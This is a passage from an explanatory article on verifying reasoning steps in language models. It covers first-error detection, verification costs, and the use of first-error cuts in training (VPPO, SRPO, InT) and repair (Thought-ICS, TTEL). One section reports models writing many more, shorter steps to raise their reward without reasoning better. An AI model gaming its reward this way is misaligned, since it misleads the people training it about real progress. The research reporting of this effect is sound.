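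*NCV* (node-wise consistency verification; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the steps further into single claims, or nodes. A model votes yes or no three times on each claim and stops at the first claim that fails. With Qwen2.5-32B on olympiad problems, this found 55.8% of first errors, compared with 25.3% for a majority vote among eight readings of the whole solution. But it passed only 69.3% of the error-free solutions, while the majority vote passed 95.9%, because false alarms build up when there are many small claims to check. With Llama-3.3-70B, the gain in errors found and the loss from false alarms cancelled out, and both methods averaged 58.0.

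The node-wise method and *Graph of Verification* both stop at the first error, so they are careful ways to find t. They don't check the tail, so users still have to decide how to treat it.

It makes sense to keep checking a proof after an error, because one lemma may fail while others hold. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module's argument, assuming that the results cited in it are correct. In another request, the model turns the module reports into verdicts on the original steps.

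In one example, a proposition shows that a set can't contain both d and −d, but a later lemma uses it as if it showed that all nonzero members have the same sign. The mistake is easier to see when the lemma is shown next to the exact statement it relies on.

By combining eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, Barkallah and colleagues found roughly 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. This was about the same as reading the whole proof, but with 28% fewer false flags per proof. They also tried grading each original step separately, with and without the full solution in view, but neither version balanced errors found against false flags as well as the full method. At least for proofs, splitting up the work isn't enough without stating what each piece relies on.

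On 100 research papers whose authors later admitted an error, the proposed method and the ordinary one each missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

For agents that search for information, the premises include documents as well as earlier steps, so a step can follow from the previous one and still have no evidence to support it. *Graph of Verification* has no separate check for documents. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) proposes checking at each step whether the documents cover the question, whether the reasoning addresses the question, and whether the documents support the reasoning.

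### What each approach costs

The number of model requests varies widely. The table assumes a 50-step chain with its first error in step 12 and a verifier that makes no mistakes.

| Method | Requests | What happens to the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the first error, then apply the rule | 1 | flagged automatically |
| Judge steps in order, stop at the error, then apply the rule | 12 | flagged automatically |
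| Three votes per step, stopping at the error | 36 | no verdict |
| Ask for every verdict in one request | 1 | judged |
| Judge every step in a separate request | 50 | judged |
| Find and check every step's premises | 150 | judged |

The premise method needs three requests per step, one each to list the premises, check the arithmetic and check the logic. Hard2Verify's prompt gets all 50 verdicts in a single request, so the rule doesn't save any requests there. It does remove the text the model would have to write about the steps after the first error, and it may let the model check earlier steps more carefully.

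If each step is checked in a separate request that includes all the earlier steps, the model also has to reread a lot. For 50 steps, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps in total, compared with 78 if it stops at step 12. *VeryTrace* (2026), which presents another method that checks each step, says this kind of checking is acceptable for moderately long chains but could take a lot of compute for very long ones.

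Showing the model only a step's premises makes each check shorter, and Barkallah and colleagues found that the length of their checks didn't grow with the length of the proof. But the premises still have to be identified, and to do this ReasonDiag, the tool by Chen and colleagues, sends GPT-5 the whole chain so far for every checkable step.

Short verdicts can offset the number of requests. Zhang and colleagues report these average costs for Qwen2.5-32B:

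| Method | F1 | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole solution | 45.2 | 177 |
| Majority of eight readings | 49.3 | 1,619 |
| Node-wise, yes-or-no votes | 61.4 | 28 |

A token is a word or part of a word. The counts appear to cover only what the model writes, and each yes-or-no check also has to read the problem and the earlier claims, so the real saving is smaller. A version that reasons about each claim before voting scored 69.0, but the paper gives no token count for it. (Its main results table attributes the 69.0 to the yes-or-no version, which seems to be a slip.)

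The choice of model can affect cost more than the number of tokens does. Checking all 200 Hard2Verify solutions once with Opus 4.6 cost Wang and colleagues $79.13. Their three debating copies of gpt-oss-120b used over seven times as many tokens and nearly eleven times as many requests, but cost $12.35 and scored higher. A cheaper version, in which one more request merged the three lists of defects, cost $6.50 and scored 80.3.

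Some methods also improve a single reading without repeating it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found that a model's readiness to reject a step is visible in its internal activity just before it starts writing about that step. Adjusting that activity makes the model stricter or more lenient. Making it stricter on every solution finds more errors but also rejects more correct solutions, so they first estimate whether a solution is sound and adjust the strictness accordingly. With Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify, this beat a vote among several readings by 2.2 points with about a seventh of the computation.

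The rule saves time more obviously for human annotators, because they can stop reading at the first error. Hard2Verify's annotators took 90 minutes on average to grade a solution and another 63 to review it, which comes to about 510 hours in total, or 16 minutes per step. Under the rule, they could have skipped at least the 622 wrong steps that came after a first error, a third of all the steps. If every step took equally long, that would have saved at least 170 hours.

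No one has timed both kinds of labelling on the same solutions, and some steps may take longer to check than others. Once an annotator knows that step 4 is wrong, it may take only a moment to see that step 5 relies on it. Later steps that don't rely on the error, which are the ones the rule mislabels, probably take longer because the annotator has to check them from scratch.

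## What is the first-error cut good for in training and repair?

Training and repair often need only the steps before the first error. A training method can reward those steps, and a repair method can keep them and have the model write the rest again. Neither requires knowing which later steps are correct, so cutting the chain at the first error can be useful even where most flags on later steps would be false alarms. But the cut has to fall in roughly the right place, and the model has to be able to find a better way to continue.

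### Rewarding the opening

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the attempts that earn rewards more likely. GRPO, a standard method for language models, has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the group average. If some attempts succeed and others fail, training makes every step of the failed ones less likely, including the correct steps.

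*Save the Good Prefix* introduces a method called VPPO that treats failed attempts differently:

1. The model numbers its steps as it writes.
2. If the final answer is wrong, a PRM scores the steps. The first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first error.
3. The opening earns a reward of 0.5, and everything from the error onwards earns 0.
4. Training subtracts the group average, then makes text with a positive result more likely and text with a negative result less likely.

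Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and the opening makes up 34% of each wrong one. The group's average reward is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.34)/8, or about 0.38. The right attempts then get +0.62, the openings of the wrong ones +0.12, and their tails −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, GRPO provides no training signal because every attempt's reward equals the average. VPPO still gives the openings +0.33 and the tails −0.17.

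On easy questions, this calculation can give the openings negative values. If six of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.79 and the openings get −0.29. The researchers set these negative values to zero for the most capable model they trained, but not for the other two.

VPPO penalises the whole tail, as if every step in it were wrong. This does little more harm than GRPO, which penalises those steps too. VPPO applies the penalty only to failed attempts. The pens solution that repairs its error ends with the right bill, so the PRM never checks it, and every step earns the full reward, including the wrong step 2 and the correct steps after it.

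### How much sound work do failed attempts contain?

The researchers examined 3,000 wrong answers that a small Qwen model gave during training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and the correct opening averaged 34% of the steps. The PRM located the first errors. On a sample of about 300 answers, it placed the error earlier than OpenAI's o1 did in 25% of cases and later in 9%, so the correct openings may be somewhat longer than measured.

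They also tested whether the openings were useful, on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition. On eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts from scratch, it reached a right answer by continuing from the opening of at least one failed attempt. The reverse happened for only one problem. However, the model made 32 new attempts from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem, so some of the extra successes probably came from the extra tries.

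The training results are better evidence. The table gives average accuracy on eight test sets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | PRM scores added to the reward | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, without extended thinking | 37.1% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points and took only about 1.1 times as long per training step. The gains were modest and uneven, with about two-thirds of the 8B model's gain coming from one set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%.

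The method in the fourth column used a PRM to score every step, averaged the scores and added the average to the reward for the answer. It did worse than GRPO with all three models. At least in this comparison, a PRM was more useful for finding one position than for scoring the whole chain.

The paper also has a theoretical argument for rewarding correct openings. It considers a problem with H steps and two choices at each, where only one path leads to the answer. If only complete solutions earn a reward, the number of attempts needed grows at least as fast as 2^H/H. If correct openings earn one too, it grows roughly in proportion to H. Leaving out constants, a 20-step problem would take about 52,000 attempts in the first case and 20 in the second. But the argument depends on the checker always finding the first wrong turn and the model being unable to recover from one, so the real advantage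 is much smaller.

### Shorter steps, more reward

As a side effect, rewarding the whole opening led the models to write many more steps. Suppose a long step contains several correct lines and then a mistake. The whole step counts as wrong, so none of it earns a reward. If the model splits it into five short steps with the mistake in the last, the first four become part of the opening and earn a reward, so the model's reward goes up even though its reasoning is no better.

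The researchers fixed this by not rewarding the last part of the opening, a stretch with as many tokens as the question. Small steps just before the error therefore no longer earned a reward. The number of steps stayed much lower, and accuracy improved more than when the whole opening earned a reward.

This fix can remove a short opening completely. In the version of the pens solution that ends at 138.60, the only step before the error is "There are 12 × 8 = 96 pens", which is shorter than the question, so VPPO would give that step no reward.

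### Cutting and trying again

The same cut can repair an answer without any training. Thought-ICS, the method Samanta and colleagues built around writing one complete thought at a time, works like this:

1. The model writes a solution, thought by thought.
2. A verifier decides whether the final answer is right. If it is, the process stops.
3. The model rereads its solution and names the first wrong thought.
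4. The system deletes that thought and everything after it.
5. The model continues from what remains, and the process returns to step 2.

In tests of eight open models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions, accuracy rose by 20 to 40% over ordinary reasoning when the verifier had the right answers. This let the verifier flag a wrong answer, but not show where the error was.

Not all of this improvement came from finding the error. The model keeps trying until a verifier with the answer key accepts its answer, so it can also succeed by elimination, especially on multiple-choice questions. The smallest Llama model rose from 20% to 63% on multiple-choice science questions, but only from 7% to 12% on AIME problems, where guessing hardly helps. The experiment lacks a comparison with a model that starts from scratch on each try, with the same verifier and the same number of tries.

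Writing thought by thought also helped without any correction. GPT-OSS-120B solved 24% of the AIME problems with ordinary reasoning, 65% when it wrote one thought at a time, and 70% after correction. The rise from 24% to 65% may be partly due to the set-up, which limited ordinary solutions to 2,048 tokens but allowed up to 100 separate thoughts.

Without an answer key, the model has to verify its own answers, and it often rejects right ones. On average, this broke 10.9% of the initially right answers and fixed 6.2% of the wrong ones. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the AIME problems fell from 65% to 46%. Samanta and colleagues added a safeguard that returns the first answer if the process ends without one the model accepts. This raised the score to 67%, only two points above where it started.

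*Test-Time Scaling via Error Localization* (Chitale, Madhavan and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities to find where to cut, instead of asking the model to name a step. Its method, TTEL, computes the probability the model assigns to each token of its own failed attempt, once with feedback about the attempt and once without. TTEL compares the two sets of probabilities to locate the error, cuts the attempt there, and generates a new ending.

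With TTEL, Qwen3-8B solved 71.0% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench within 64 attempts. Reusing the openings reduced the number of generated tokens to 360,400, from 735,000 for independent attempts. Chitale and colleagues also report that TTEL outperformed competing methods on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

### Training on the new endings

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) turns cutting and retrying into a training method called SRPO. The model makes four ordinary attempts at a problem. It also takes a failed attempt, identifies the first wrong thought, and writes four new endings from just before it. Training compares these endings with one another and changes only how the model writes them, since they share the same opening.

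SRPO throws away the old tail, so no one has to label it. Unlike VPPO, it doesn't reward the opening or penalise the old tail.

The researchers also trained models with random cuts to test whether the position of the cut matters. On 383 programming problems, these models learned about as fast as models trained with GRPO, while models trained with SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster and ended with higher ones. The final tests used the training problems with different checks on the code, so they don't measure how well the skill transfers to new problems.

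A second experiment did test transfer. After training on 400 olympiad problems, SRPO scored best on seven of ten test sets with a Qwen model and on six with an OLMo model. But the Qwen model's score on olympiad problems fell slightly, from 26.0% before any training to 25.5%. Its largest gains were in areas such as physics, where its score rose from 26.6% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs. The evidence that well-placed cuts speed up learning is therefore stronger for programming than for mathematics.

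### Cutting too early or too late

An early cut discards some correct steps, but the model can write them again. A late cut keeps the error in the text from which the model continues. In VPPO a late cut would reward the error, which is why the threshold is 0.8 instead of the more usual 0.5. On 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, the PRM's cuts fell as follows:

| Position of the cut | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
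|---|---|---|
| Exact | 61.3% | 63.2% |
| Too early | 11.2% | 25.0% |
| Too late | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| No error found | 12.9% | 4.5% |

The higher threshold hardly changes how often the PRM is exactly right, but it halves the number of late cuts. If the PRM finds no error in a wrong answer, VPPO gives the whole answer no reward, so that failure is fairly harmless too.

A cut made too late leaves the error in place, as one Thought-ICS example shows. A third of the particles moving at a certain speed survive long enough to reach a detector, and the model must find the speed at which two-thirds would survive. It sets up an inequality backwards in step 6 but locates the error at step 10. After the first cit, it continues from steps 1 to 9, which still contain the backwards inequality, and reaches the same wrong answer. It then locates the error at step 6, continues from steps 1 to 5, and gets the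 right answer.

Across the Thought-ICS experiments, a new ending was two to four times as likely to be right if the opening contained no error. The absolute difference was only about five percentage points, because a single retry seldom worked either way. In the programming experiment with SRPO, about half the cuts came too late, judged against positions chosen by Claude Opus 4.5. At least one of four new endings was right for 28.7% of the openings without an error and 16.3% of those with one. A late cut therefore makes repair less likely but still possible, though some of the difference may arise because errors are easier to locate in easier problems.

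Early cuts can even succeed for the wrong reason. In another Thought-ICS example, a tournament has twice as many right-handed as left-handed players, and the left-handers win 40% more games. The model's first answer is 276 games, from 8 left-handers and 16 right-handers. This fits the equations but is impossible, because those left-handers would need 161 wins and can have at most 156. The model marks step 1, where it set up the equations, as the error. It starts again, writes essentially the same equations, and tries 3 left-handers. This gives the correct answer, 36 games, but the model still doesn't check whether the left-handers could win that many. The original equations were correct, and the retry succeeded because the model happened to try a different number.

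In long agent runs, a badly placed restart can be worse than none, as Shen and colleagues found with software agents.

### When a sound opening isn't enough

A retry helps only if the model can write the right step. *InT* tests this on 334 hard mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had failed 128 times each. The model compared one of its failed attempts with a human-written solution, found the first error and wrote a single replacement step. It then made 32 attempts to finish the problem from each of several starting points:

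| Starting point | Right answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| The sound opening | 0.073% | 31 |
| The opening and the original wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| The opening and a replacement written without the human solution | 0.171% | 47 |
| The opening and a replacement written with the human solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Removing the wrong step made almost no difference, and continuing from the opening was no better than starting again. The replacement step raised the success rate more than twentyfold, but mostly when the model could consult the human solution. On problems this hard, finding the first error isn't enough, because the model still lacks a correct step to replace it.

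InT trains the model on the steps before the first error, followed by a replacement for the wrong step, then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning. Together, the two stages improved accuracy by nearly 14% on a set of olympiad-level problems.

InT uses the tail to rule out errors that the model later corrects, but once it has chosen where to cut, it discards the tail, as the other methods do. According to the paper, InT corrects only the first error because later errors often result from it and may disappear once it is fixed.

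### Is anything after the first error worth keeping?

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined errors individually instead of cutting at the first one. They located errors in answers to hard science and general-knowledge questions, turned each error into a separate question, and asked the model each one four times. Only 15.55% of the errors recurred in at least two of the four attempts. The others seem to be slips that the model usually avoids, although a separate question may be easier than the same step inside a long chain.

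This helps explain why the repair results differ so much. After a slip, retrying from the same opening steps will often go better. If the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, it needs a corrected step, as in InT.

When Li and colleagues corrected one of the persistent errors and let the model continue, accuracy rose from 6.17% to 11.05%. On the science questions, it rose by between 22.7 and 24.4 percentage points. The overall figure is low because many of the other questions were too hard for the models to finish even with the correction.

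A small correction can help a lot when the model is able to do the rest. In a planning puzzle, models had to search through combinations of resources and record whether each one was new or already seen. Confusing the two accounted for about two-thirds of first errors. Correcting one error in this record raised the success rate from 16.5% to 45.4%, and just telling the model whether the next combination was new or already seen raised it to 44.5%.

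Repairing a later error can preserve useful work that a cut at the first error would lose. In the mailing run, only the choice of the wrong date column in step 4 needs repair. A cut at the harmless miscount in step 2 would also discard step 3, which is sound. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* applies a similar idea to training models that use tools. Its method uses repeated continuations to find the first irrecoverable step, then concentrates the correction on that step and what follows.

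None of these repairs reuses the old text after the corrected step. In the pens solution, one could change 134 to 144, keep the line about the notebooks, and recalculate only the total and the discount. But this would require knowing which steps depend on the error, and models make mistakes about that too. For short written reasoning, discarding everything after the corrected step is probably better, since rewriting a few correct lines takes little compute and leftover errors can mislead the model.

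Sound later steps are more worth keeping in an agent run, where repeating them might take another hour of computing or another round of questions to a customer. The comparison by Yang and colleagues suggests that steps after the first error can also be worth labelling as training data for a process reward model (PRM) when solutions are scarce.
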